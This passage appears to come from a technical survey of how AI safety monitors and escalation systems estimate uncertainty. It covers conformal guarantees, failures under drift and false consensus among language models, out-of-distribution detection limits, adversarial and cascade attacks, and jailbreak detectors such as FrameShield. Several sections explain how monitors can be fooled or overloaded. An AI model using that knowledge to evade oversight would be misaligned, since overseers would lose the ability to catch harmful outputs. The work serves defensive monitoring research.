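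The derivation treats the accuracy measured on the calibration set as exact, so the result is closer to an estimate than a guarantee. If 60 of 100 calibration answers were correct, the true accuracy could easily be 55%, which would lower the 90% to 82.5%. Across six datasets, 75% of the answers the system gave were correct on average.

A single confidence threshold also mixes two kinds of failure, wrong answers to answerable questions and answers to questions that have no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) uses a separate score and a separate limit for each. The system may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the questions that the model would get wrong, with 90% confidence that both limits hold. With Llama-3.1-8B, the system met both limits and still gave 12 of the model's 16 correct answers in the test, compared with 5 for a single confidence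 threshold.

Unlike the other guarantees, these limit misses, so the calibration data must contain enough failures. Wagner had only 18 to 22 wrongly answered questions per model for certification. Even a system that declined all of 20 such questions could not certify a limit below about 14%. When Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits, it certified a limit for Llama in 68 of them and for the smaller Gemma 2 2B in 18. Miss rates on fresh test data rarely exceeded the certified limits.

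### Passing uncertain judgements to stronger judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a cascade that predicts which of two texts people would prefer. Mistral-7B judges first, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 if the earlier models are unsure. If GPT-4 is also unsure, the system gives no verdict. Each model has its own confidence threshold, which Jung and colleagues set by running exact binomial tests in a fixed order on 500 labelled pairs. Calibrate-Then-Delegate, a safety-monitoring cascade described in a later section, also calibrates its threshold.

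To measure confidence, they show each judge examples of several annotators' choices, have it imitate each annotator and average the results. The more the simulated annotators agree, the higher the confidence. The method cut GPT-4's calibration error by about half on a set of chatbot answers.

On pairs of summaries, the cascade's target was to agree with the majority of human annotators at least 90% of the time. It met this target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits, in line with the intended 90% of splits, and gave a verdict on 55.7% of pairs. GPT-4 made 43.5% of those verdicts. A simpler rule, which accepted GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence score reached 90%, met the target in only 42% of splits. On pairs of chatbot answers, with an 85% target, the cascade gave a verdict on 63.2% of pairs, and GPT-4 made 17.5% of those verdicts.

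The savings depend on how the system measures confidence. In the chatbot test, simulating five annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. Simulating one annotator cost about two-thirds of that GPT-4 baseline, and the cascade still gave verdicts on 60.9% of pairs.

Passing the undecided pairs to a person may not settle them. Jung and colleagues collected several human judgements per pair and found that 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on undecided pairs, compared with 90.2% on the others. Many of the undecided pairs are ambiguous cases, where escalation has little value.

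### Averages and labels

Conformal prediction's 95% guarantee is an average over calibration sets and inputs. The true inclusion rate varies between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for sets of 999 examples and about 2.2 points for sets of 99.

Differences between groups of inputs can be much larger. Suppose a detector has a false alarm rate of 2% on messages in English and 32% on messages in another language, which make up a tenth of traffic. The average is still the guaranteed 5%. The designer can calibrate each language separately, but this requires enough examples of each and works only for groups the designer thought of. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Barber and colleagues that no method can achieve an exact guarantee for each individual input without further assumptions about the data.

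A certificate also depends on who decides what counts as an error. Liu and colleagues studied systems that turn questions into database queries. Developers usually grade these systems by running each query on one database and comparing the result with that of a reference query. But queries for "people over 60" and "people over 65" return the same table if nobody in the database is between those ages. Two experts judged the answers without seeing the automatic grades. They found that certificates set at 10% allowed wrong answers on 20.0% of questions with one model and 17.2% with another.

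Running each query on many databases caught some of the false matches, but it also rejected many answers that the experts accepted. Both automatic methods matched the experts on only 74% to 80% of the answers on which the experts agreed with each other. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had a milder problem with grading errors. They estimated that their automatic grader could understate the true error rate by up to five percentage points, so their 8.2% could really be as high as 13.2%, above the 10% limit. A certificate for a harm monitor would likewise depend on the judgement of whoever labelled the calibration messages.

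### When the system or its inputs change

Exchangeability can fail without any change in the inputs. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only how they ran eight small language models, varying *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, and *temperature*, which controls how concentrated the model's probabilities are on its top choice. With a 90% target on a set of exam questions, the inclusion rate averaged 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. When the settings differed, it averaged 63.9%, and the worst combination gave 50.8%.

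In an invented example, a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and a rule calibrated at a temperature of 1 keeps answers with a probability of at least 0.25. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The second answer drops out of the set, even though the ranking is unchanged. A system that acts whenever only one answer remains would then stop escalating this question. An operator could cause this with a routine change to save memory or make the output less random. The effect varied widely between models and datasets, and in some cases the inclusion rate went up.

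Changes in the world can also shift the scores. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, uses a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely separate distributions) to compare scores from before and after the change. On the tasks where the guarantee failed worst, the difference was between 0.68 and 0.96.

When new inputs differ from the calibration data, the inclusion rate can't fall by more than the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. With an 88% target and a distance of 0.30, for example, at least 58% of sets still contain the correct answer. *C-GRPO* (2026) gives a bound based on this distance and tests it on a model calibrated with school mathematics problems. The inclusion rate stayed well above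 the bound even on graduate-level science questions. But designers can rarely know the distance before the new inputs arrive.

Some shifts do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on the outputs of one group of chatbots and tested it on those of another. It still met its targets in more than 90% of splits and gave only slightly fewer verdicts. This is a mild test, though, because the two groups probably produced similar text.

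Hu and Su found a more serious failure in systems where language models read each other's answers. They calibrated four models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone, then gave the models made-up conversations in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer. The inclusion rate fell from 90% to 74%. It stayed above 90% when the other participants disagreed among themselves or all gave the correct answer.

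The failure can also stop the system from escalating. Hu and Su tested a rule that acts when the prediction set contains one answer and otherwise asks a person. When the false consensus had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, a combination of the four models acted on the wrong answer without asking in 12% of cases. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, did so in 71%. The false consensus had made the models confident, so a trigger based on their uncertainty didn't fire.

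An average can hide such failures. When false answers accompanied only a selected 10% of questions, the inclusion rate fell by 40 percentage points on those questions but by only 4 points overall.

### Repairs for drift

If the mix of inputs changes but the model responds to each input as before, the designer can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. This requires a good estimate of how the mix has changed. Reweighting had no effect in Hu and Su's experiment, because the questions were the same and only the models' responses had changed. Calibrating each model separately also left three of the four models well below the 90% target.

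Doula and Mühlhäuser propose calibrating under every setting the operator might use and then applying the loosest of the resulting thresholds. This restores the guarantee for all those settings, but where a stricter threshold would have been enough, the prediction sets are larger than necessary, which means more escalation. The guarantee doesn't cover settings that the designer didn't include.

A more direct fix is to calibrate on the changed conditions. When Hu and Su calibrated on questions that came with the false consensus, the inclusion rate returned to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four possible answers. The system then decided only 3.6% of questions alone, compared with 44.6% when it answered without other participants. This fix also requires the designer to know in advance which questions will come with false answers, and a designer who knew that could remove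 those answers instead.

A stricter error level helps, with a similar drawback. With the level at 5% instead of 10%, the combined system acted wrongly on 1.9% of flipped questions, down from 12.1%. It also decided 2.6% of the questions with a false consensus on its own, down from 9.2%.

The designer can also recalibrate regularly on recent inputs. Reviewers label the escalated inputs anyway, but these are not exchangeable with the inputs the system accepts, so reviewers must also check a random sample of accepted ones. In the earlier service, a daily sample of 230 would take only about 1% of the reviewers' time. But the monitor misses 400 harmful messages among the 980,000 it accepts each day, so the sample would include one of these only about once every eleven days. If the number of missed messages doubled, reviewers could take months to notice.

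## Theory of detection when inputs are unknown or hostile

Recalibration corrects a threshold only once the calibration sample includes the changed inputs. A monitor also receives inputs from sources that nobody sampled and inputs written to evade it. In both cases, the new inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration sample, so any guarantee has to rest on other assumptions.

### Confidence far from the training data

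Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that many common networks become more confident as inputs get stranger. A confidence threshold can therefore fail to escalate such inputs. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

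Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score of every label is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger factors eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, where each score changes at a constant rate. In almost every direction, the gap between the highest score and the others then grows without limit, so the probability of the top label approaches 100%.

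Suppose a network trained on inputs x between −4 and 4 scores "dog" higher than "cat" by 0.5x. At x = 4, the edge of the training data, the probability of "dog" is 88%. At x = 20, it is 99.995%. A system with a 95% cutoff would escalate the familiar input and accept the unfamiliar one. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that the network becomes too confident at a larger x.

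The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore tested networks on images of random noise, which they brightened until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median brightening factor was only 1.5. They then clipped the brightened images to the allowed pixel range, and the networks for all four datasets were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

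Training can reduce the problem. When Hein and colleagues also trained the networks to be unsure about noise, including the most misleading images near each noise image, the share of overconfident predictions fell to between 0% and 3.4% on three datasets and to 50.2% on the fourth. But the new training didn't help with every kind of unfamiliar image. They measured detection by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector correctly ranks a random pair of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. For a CIFAR-10 network shown photographs from CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.856 with ordinary training and 0.852 with the new training.

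Changing the architecture gives stronger guarantees. Hein and colleagues prove that a network whose scores depend on distance from the training examples gives every label nearly equal probability when an input is far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to an ordinary network and proves that this class eventually dominates the original ones as inputs move away from the training data. Neither result helps with an unfamiliar input that lies close to the training data.

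Text can't be multiplied by a number, so the theorem has little bearing on a language model's inputs. It does apply to a linear activation probe, whose score is a linear function of the model's activations. If an input moves the activations far enough towards the "harmless" side, the probe will score it as harmless with high confidence, whatever its content. Experiments are needed to show whether unfamiliar text has this effect.

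### What normal examples can't teach

Confidence is a by-product of training a model for another task, so a detector trained to spot unfamiliar inputs might do better. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask what such a detector can learn from normal inputs alone in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call the task learnable if a single training method, given enough examples, can get as close as desired to the best available detector. The method must do this at a known rate for every combination of normal and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

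Their first impossibility theorem concerns overlap between normal and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and unfamiliar ones between 8 and 18. Values between 8 and 10 could come from either source, and the detector must accept or reject them. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, it should accept these values, and it will misclassify 2% of all inputs. If 90% are unfamiliar, it should reject them, and it will again misclassify 2%, whereas accepting them would raise the error to 18%. A detector trained only on normal examples can't learn where the unfamiliar inputs lie or how common they are, so no training method can make the right choice in both cases.

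Overlap is likely in a monitor's traffic. The system administrator and the intruder from the earlier example could send exactly the same words.

Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail even when they don't overlap with normal ones. After a detector has seen a thousand normal examples between 0 and 1, a new input at 0.5005 might fall between two of them. It could be normal, or it could come from an unfamiliar source whose inputs all lie in that gap. Fang and colleagues prove that for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Messages of limited length meet this condition, but there are so many of them that meeting it offers no practical reassurance.

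*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, so choosing a better threshold can't solve the problem. The paper concludes that different settings need different detectors.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that learning is possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every possible normal input. The detector can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the normal region. If the normal region also has a known maximum size, the designer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

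That number can be enormous. With one feature between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1, ten cells of width 0.1 cover the whole range, and one example in each cell is enough to accept everything in it. With ten such features, it takes about 10¹⁵ cells to keep all points in the same cell within 0.1 of each other. Real data usually occupy a small part of the space, which may be why detectors work better in practice than this worst case suggests. Garov and Chaudhuri offer a similar explanation, that the usual test sets have favourable properties, but an attacker has an incentive to look for inputs that lack them.

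### Detecting small hostile changes

Most theory about attackers concerns *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. Classifying them correctly is hard, so many researchers have tried to detect and reject them instead. Detection would be enough for an escalation system, since the expert could handle whatever the detector rejected.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detection is not much easier than classification, though it appears to be. He defines a classifier that can reject inputs as robust at distance ε on an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. He shows how to turn such a classifier into one that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

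The new classifier first runs the detector and uses the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input the detector accepts, and uses that label. Suppose the original is a picture of a cat at position 0 on a line, the detector is robust up to a distance of ε = 8, and an attacker moves the picture to position 4. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches from 0 to 8. It will find an accepted picture, because that range includes the original, which the detector accepts. Every accepted picture in the range has the label "cat", because all of them are within 8 of the original.

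This search would take far too long for real images. But Tramèr argues that lack of data limits robust classification more than lack of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. A very robust detector would therefore be as surprising as a very robust classifier. He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector reportedly handled 75% of images correctly at a distance of 2.9, while the best robust classifier was correct on 30% at half that distance. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

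The option to reject still has some value. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. Results from methods with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier achieved 39% accuracy under changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and a certified detector achieved 37% under changes twice as large. The option to escalate therefore roughly doubles the change a system can withstand at about the same accuracy.

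### Guarantees on arbitrary inputs

Real attackers need not keep their changes small. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) cite a study that found people posting explicit images used conspicuous tricks, such as laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a guarantee for a learner that may abstain, even if the attacker can submit anything and knows the training data, the classifier and the learning method.

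The learner, called Rejectron, first trains a classifier on labelled examples. It then receives a batch of unlabelled test inputs, some or all of which the attacker may have chosen. It searches for another rule that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees on many of the test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such rule. At that point the classifier can be wrong about only a few of the inputs it still accepts, because otherwise the correct rule would disagree with it on many of them and the search would have continued.

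Suppose a learner knows that the correct rule is an interval on a line, and its training data has positive examples from 3 to 7 and negative ones at 1 and 9. The interval must start somewhere between 1 and 3 and end somewhere between 7 and 9, so the learner can avoid all errors by abstaining in those two ranges. It can safely label an input at 20 negative, even though no training example is close to it. A learner that knows enough about the form of the rule therefore doesn't need to abstain just because an input is unfamiliar.

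The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- The learner may abstain.
- It sees a large batch of test inputs before deciding which ones to reject.
- The correct rule belongs to a known class with a finite *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way.
- The correct rule doesn't change between training and use.

A system that must answer immediately can't wait for a batch, but it can run the check on each day's inputs at the end of the day and send the rejected cases to reviewers. Checking inputs together helps because an attacker who finds one error can repeat it thousands of times, and the cluster of copies looks unusual even if each one looks ordinary.

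With n training examples, n test inputs and a VC dimension of d, the following limit holds with probability 1 − δ:

ε = √((2d/n) × log₂ 2n) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

The learner wrongly labels at most a share ε of the test batch, and would reject at most a share ε of normal inputs. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, ε is about 5.9%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no learner can do much better in general, and that halving ε takes roughly four times as much data.

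Like the conformal limits on overall error, this limit is too loose for rare harms. If one message in a thousand is harmful, ε would have to be 0.01% to ensure that the monitor passes no more than a tenth of the harmful messages. That requires about 74 billion labelled examples even if the VC dimension d is only 10, and neural networks usually have a much larger VC dimension.

The theorem also doesn't limit how many of the attacker's inputs the learner rejects. The learner should reject many of them, but without a limit, an attacker can fill the reviewers' queue. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a small share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections fall below a level proportional to √η. Ignoring constants, that level is 10% when η is 1%.

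### Cascades of certified classifiers

Some classifiers can issue a certificate, a proof that no change to a given input within a small distance ε would change its label. A designer might expect a cascade of such classifiers to inherit their guarantees. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies cascades in which the first classifier that can certify its label decides. If none can, the last one decides.

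Mangal and colleagues prove that the cascade's certificate can be false even if every member's certificates are true. The table follows their counterexample but uses invented labels. Its two inputs are within ε of each other.

| | Original input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | Harmless, not certified | Harmless, certified |
| Second classifier | Harmful, certified | Harmful, not certified |
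| Cascade | Harmful, certified | Harmless, certified |

Neither classifier changes its label, so both certificates are true. But the small alteration changes which classifier decides, and this changes the cascade's answer. The same thing can happen in a monitoring cascade if a small change makes the first checker confident enough to pass a message that it would otherwise escalate.

Mangal and colleagues wrote an attack that exploits this. One cascade for handwritten digits was supposedly correct and certified on 96.3% of test images. The attack found a successful alteration for 88.7% of those, which left the cascade correct under attack on only 11.2% of the test set. Its best member alone was correct and certified on 95.5%. Seven of the 15 cascades they tested had lower accuracy under attack than the certified accuracy of their best member. The attack did much less damage on CIFAR-10, where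 it succeeded on 3% to 18% of the supposedly certified images.

They also propose a repair in which all the classifiers vote. The system certifies the group's label only if the certified votes for it outnumber the certified votes for any other label plus all uncertified votes. With three equal voters, two certified votes for "harmful" are enough, because the third can't change the result. But every classifier must process every input, so the system doesn't save computation as a cascade does.

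### Certifying the decision to abstain

A certificate can also cover uncertainty itself. *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and chooses the most common label. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, let the classifier answer "unsure" on each copy. They build on a theorem by Cohen and colleagues from 2019, which guarantees that the most common label stays the same for any change smaller than

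R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of copies with the most common and second most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose σ is 0.25, and the classifier labels 90% of the copies "cat" and 10% "dog". The guarantee then covers changes of up to 0.32. Now let it answer "unsure" when its confidence is low, so that 80% are "cat", 5% are "dog" and 15% are "unsure". Däubener and colleagues derive two distances from such figures:

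- Up to 0.23, the system keeps answering "cat" with confidence. This protects against an attacker who wants to trigger needless escalations.
- Up to 0.41, the system answers either "cat" or "unsure". This protects against an attacker who wants a confident wrong answer.

These changes are small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and a total distance of 0.41 lets an attacker change each one by about two of 256 brightness levels.

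Däubener and colleagues set the threshold for "unsure" so that it lowered accuracy on validation images by at most one percentage point. For one standard CIFAR-10 model, accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 74.8% to 73.7%, while the share of images with both a correct label and a guarantee against confident errors at a distance of 0.2 rose from 62.9% to 63.7%. The largest gain at that distance for any of their CIFAR-10 models was 1.7 points. Computing each guarantee required up to 100,000 noisy copies of the image, so a monitor that used this method on all its traffic would probably cost more than the expert.

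Smoothing can also make conformal prediction robust. In the earlier conformal example, the system kept every label with a probability of at least 0.20, so with two labels it decided alone whenever one had a probability above 0.80. Suppose an image filter uses that threshold with probabilities averaged over noisy copies, again with σ = 0.25. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r can shift each label's average score by at most r/σ on the bell-curve scale. The designer calibrates on unaltered images, then lowers the threshold by r/σ on that scale to keep the correct label in the set despite the attack.

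For r = 0.125, the score threshold rises from 0.84 to 1.34 standard deviations. The system now keeps every label with a probability of at least 9%, so it decides alone only when one label's probability is above 91%. For r = 0.25, that figure rises to about 97%. An image whose more likely label has a probability of 85% needed no review before, but now goes to the expert whether or not anyone has attacked it. The amount of extra review depends on how many ordinary images have probabilities between the old cutoff and the new one. The guarantee still requires the unaltered images to be exchangeable with the calibration examples.

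### Why the bounds don't carry over to text

A designer can add Gaussian noise to the pixel values of an image but not directly to text, because words are discrete. The designer could instead add the noise to the numbers that represent the words inside the model. The certificate would then cover only small changes to those numbers, and an attacker who rewords the message may change them by much more.

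Another option is to count the characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one message into another. Tramèr's proof covers this count because it works for any true measure of distance. A certificate based on it could stop an attacker who relies on a few misspellings. But a limit on edits includes some changes that should alter the label, such as adding the word "not", which can reverse the meaning of a request with four keystrokes. It also excludes many changes that shouldn't alter the label, such as translating the request into another language, which changes almost every character but keeps the meaning.

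Rejectron's guarantee doesn't depend on a distance between inputs, so in principle it covers text, but it requires a known class of rules and an enormous amount of data. The other guarantees against attackers all start from an original input that the system handles correctly and assume the attacker can move only a limited distance from it. A *jailbreak*, a prompt written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse, can be a new text with no such original.

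## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Only experiments can show whether a detector would flag a newly written jailbreak. Most experiments on unfamiliar inputs use photographs, because it is easy to tell which categories an image classifier was trained on. More recent work tries to detect unusual prompts from a language model's activations, or to detect when a model gives an ordinary-looking answer for unusual reasons.

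### How the tests work

An experimenter trains a classifier on one dataset, mixes new images from that dataset with images from another, and runs the detector on all of them. Valdenegro-Toro lists common pairings, such as handwritten digits with pictures of clothing. With only one dataset, the experimenter can leave some categories out of training and use those as the unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro adds that the unfamiliar images should represent the inputs the model could receive in use. No test set can fully represent prompts that attackers haven't invented yet.

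AUROC measures how well the scores rank unfamiliar images above normal ones, but it doesn't show how much review work the detector would create. Experimenters therefore also report the false alarm rate at 95% detection. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar images, then measure the share of normal images it flags. If that share is 20%, the system would escalate one in five normal inputs.

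The usual abbreviation for this rate, FPR@95, is ambiguous. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) uses it as above, but Li and colleagues use it for the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal ones. A deployed system can only set its threshold the second way, because it has no sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

### Three scores

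A classifier computes one raw number for each label, called a *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Let zₖ be the logit of label k. The *maximum softmax probability*, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016, is the probability of the top label:

MSP(x) = maxₖ [exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)]

A low value counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. Confidence thresholds use the same number.

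*Energy* keeps information that the conversion to probabilities throws away. In its simplest form it is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

and a high value counts as unfamiliar. Suppose the logits for "cat" and "dog" are 10 and 6 for one image, and 5 and 1 for another. The top probability is 98.2% for both, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The energies are about −10 and −5. The second image shows weaker evidence for both animals, and only the energy score reflects this.

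The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the network's *features*, the numbers it computes just before the logits. Let h be the features of the new image, μ_c the average features of training images with label c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary around those averages. The distance to the nearest label is then

M(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where normal images hardly vary. Suppose the features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 in two uncorrelated directions. An image 2 units from the nearest average scores 1 if it deviates only in the first direction and 16 if it deviates only in the second.

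### Near and far

Detectors do much better when the unfamiliar images look nothing like the training data. OpenOOD, a standard framework for these tests, calls datasets of such images *far* and uses *near* for datasets whose new categories resemble the known ones. Gursoy and Mansard used it to compare 15 existing detectors on four networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC of four of these detectors on two near and three far datasets. SCALE rescales the network's late activations, and CADRef, like the Mahalanobis distance, uses the geometry of the features. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are two common network designs.

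| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.735 | 0.860 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.624 | 0.790 |
| SCALE | 0.814 | 0.965 | 0.589 | 0.750 |
| CADRef | 0.797 | 0.963 | 0.781 | 0.923 |

SCALE was the best detector on ResNet-50 but one of the worst on ViT-B/16, so a designer can't choose a detector based on its results on a different network.

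The false alarm rates are more discouraging. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar images on ResNet-50, SCALE had to flag 17% of normal images when the unfamiliar ones were far and 60% when they were near. The lowest rate for near images in the comparison was 47%, for a different detector on a different network. A system that can escalate only 2% of inputs could not use thresholds anywhere close to these.

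Larger pretrained models still detect far datasets better than near ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. With ImageNet as the normal data, the method's AUROC was 0.967 on Textures, a far dataset of patterned surfaces, and 0.842 on NINCO, a near one. With the small photographs of CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the method separated handwritten digits perfectly, but its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.918.

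Researchers also don't agree on where to draw the line between near and far. Gursoy and Mansard count iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, as far in their tests, while Valdenegro-Toro lists it as near. A harmful prompt that closely resembles legitimate requests is presumably more like the near case.

### Do the scores measure unfamiliarity?

Li and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty is a poor stand-in for unfamiliarity, and they think no better formula will fix these scores. A network trained to tell known categories apart learns features for that task, which may be useless for recognising anything else. In one test, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, so it never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When they then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than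 guessing.

To find out how much of the problem comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even so, with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC on a hard near dataset was more than five percentage points short of perfect. They treat this shortfall as an error that no detector using those features can remove. That claim is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

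The features often contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar images, but the detector has no way to identify which features matter. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. However, finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the directions that worked best for one dataset made detection worse on others.

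Scores based on uncertainty failed in both ways described earlier. They separated ImageNet photographs of several objects from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as about normal images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks.

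The same thing happened with text. Li and colleagues took a language model that was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. When they used its uncertainty scores to filter inputs at the same 95% threshold, they accepted over 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI, and over 92% from a third, QNLI.

This matters more for escalation if the model errs on the inputs that get through. SNLI poses the same task as the training data, so the model may well answer many of its questions correctly, and sending them all to an expert would waste the expert's time. But every label the classifier can give a photograph from an unknown category is wrong, so a confidence score that lets most such photographs through also fails to detect errors.

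### Proposed repairs

Researchers have also combined scores, hoping that they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added the softmax and Mahalanobis scores together and found a gain for some networks on textures, but no clear advantage on two other datasets. Gursoy and Mansard's detector combines energy with two other signals, which measure how close the image is to getting a different label and whether the prediction stays the same when the image is flipped or cropped. On images altered to fool the classifier, by an attacker who ignored the detector, it had a higher average AUROC than any of the 15 existing detectors on all four networks, but that average was still only 0.62 to 0.72. On ordinary unfamiliar images, seven of the 15 did better.

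Others argue that the right signal is epistemic uncertainty, which designers can estimate by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Li and colleagues reply that with unlimited normal data the networks would all agree, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They also trained a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that explicitly estimates this uncertainty, and it got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training data grew. Their argument assumes that enough normal data determines the model's predictions on every input. Young's example of places A and B shows that this assumption can fail for a learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with its data. Ordinary neural networks don't do this, so Li and colleagues' objection still applies to most detectors in use.

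Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs works better, but mainly for inputs that resemble the examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third class for "anything else". The network then put bottles and cans in the third class, but often did not do so with hamsters and mice. Another version, *outlier exposure*, trains the network to give every label equal probability on a set of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most datasets with new categories but cut accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A system trained this way would need the expert more often for inputs it could otherwise have handled.

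Modelling only the normal data, to estimate how probable each input is, doesn't avoid these problems, because an input's probability among normal data doesn't determine whether it came from somewhere else. Suppose normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −1 and 1 are equally probable among normal inputs, so a perfect model of the normal data gives them the same score. If both sources are equally common, an input at 1 is as likely to be unfamiliar as normal, while an input at −1 is about 55 times more likely to be normal. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs, which is also why the impossibility results in the previous section arise.

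### Detecting jailbreaks by their framing

Because detectors for language models can't rely on a fixed list of labels, many of them record the activations that ordinary prompts produce and flag prompts whose activations look different. The hope is that a jailbreak produces unusual activations even when its text reads naturally.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) presents such a detector, FrameShield, for attacks that keep a harmful goal but change how the prompt presents it. A request for help cheating in online exams might become a request for a film scene in which a character cheats. Their method separates the goal of a prompt from its *framing* and looks for anomalies only in the framing.

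GPT-4.1 wrote prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and prompts that share a framing but differ in goal. The full set contains 6,269 prompts. A small network then learns to convert the language model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training moves two prompts' framing numbers closer together if the prompts share a framing and further apart if they don't. It does the same for the goal numbers.

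The detector resembles the Mahalanobis distance. It records the framing numbers of about 1,200 harmless reference prompts, then ignores the directions that account for 80% of their variation. The anomaly score measures how far a new prompt departs from the reference prompts in the remaining directions. Farzam and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so about 5% of new harmless prompts should trigger an alarm if they resemble the reference prompts.

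The experiments covered eight small open language models. With activations from the final layer, the method's accuracy ranged from 58% to 82%. With activations from a layer chosen for each model, it ranged from 74% to 94%, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier detector. Choosing the layer required 125 harmful prompts as well as 125 harmless ones, so this version doesn't rely on ordinary prompts alone.

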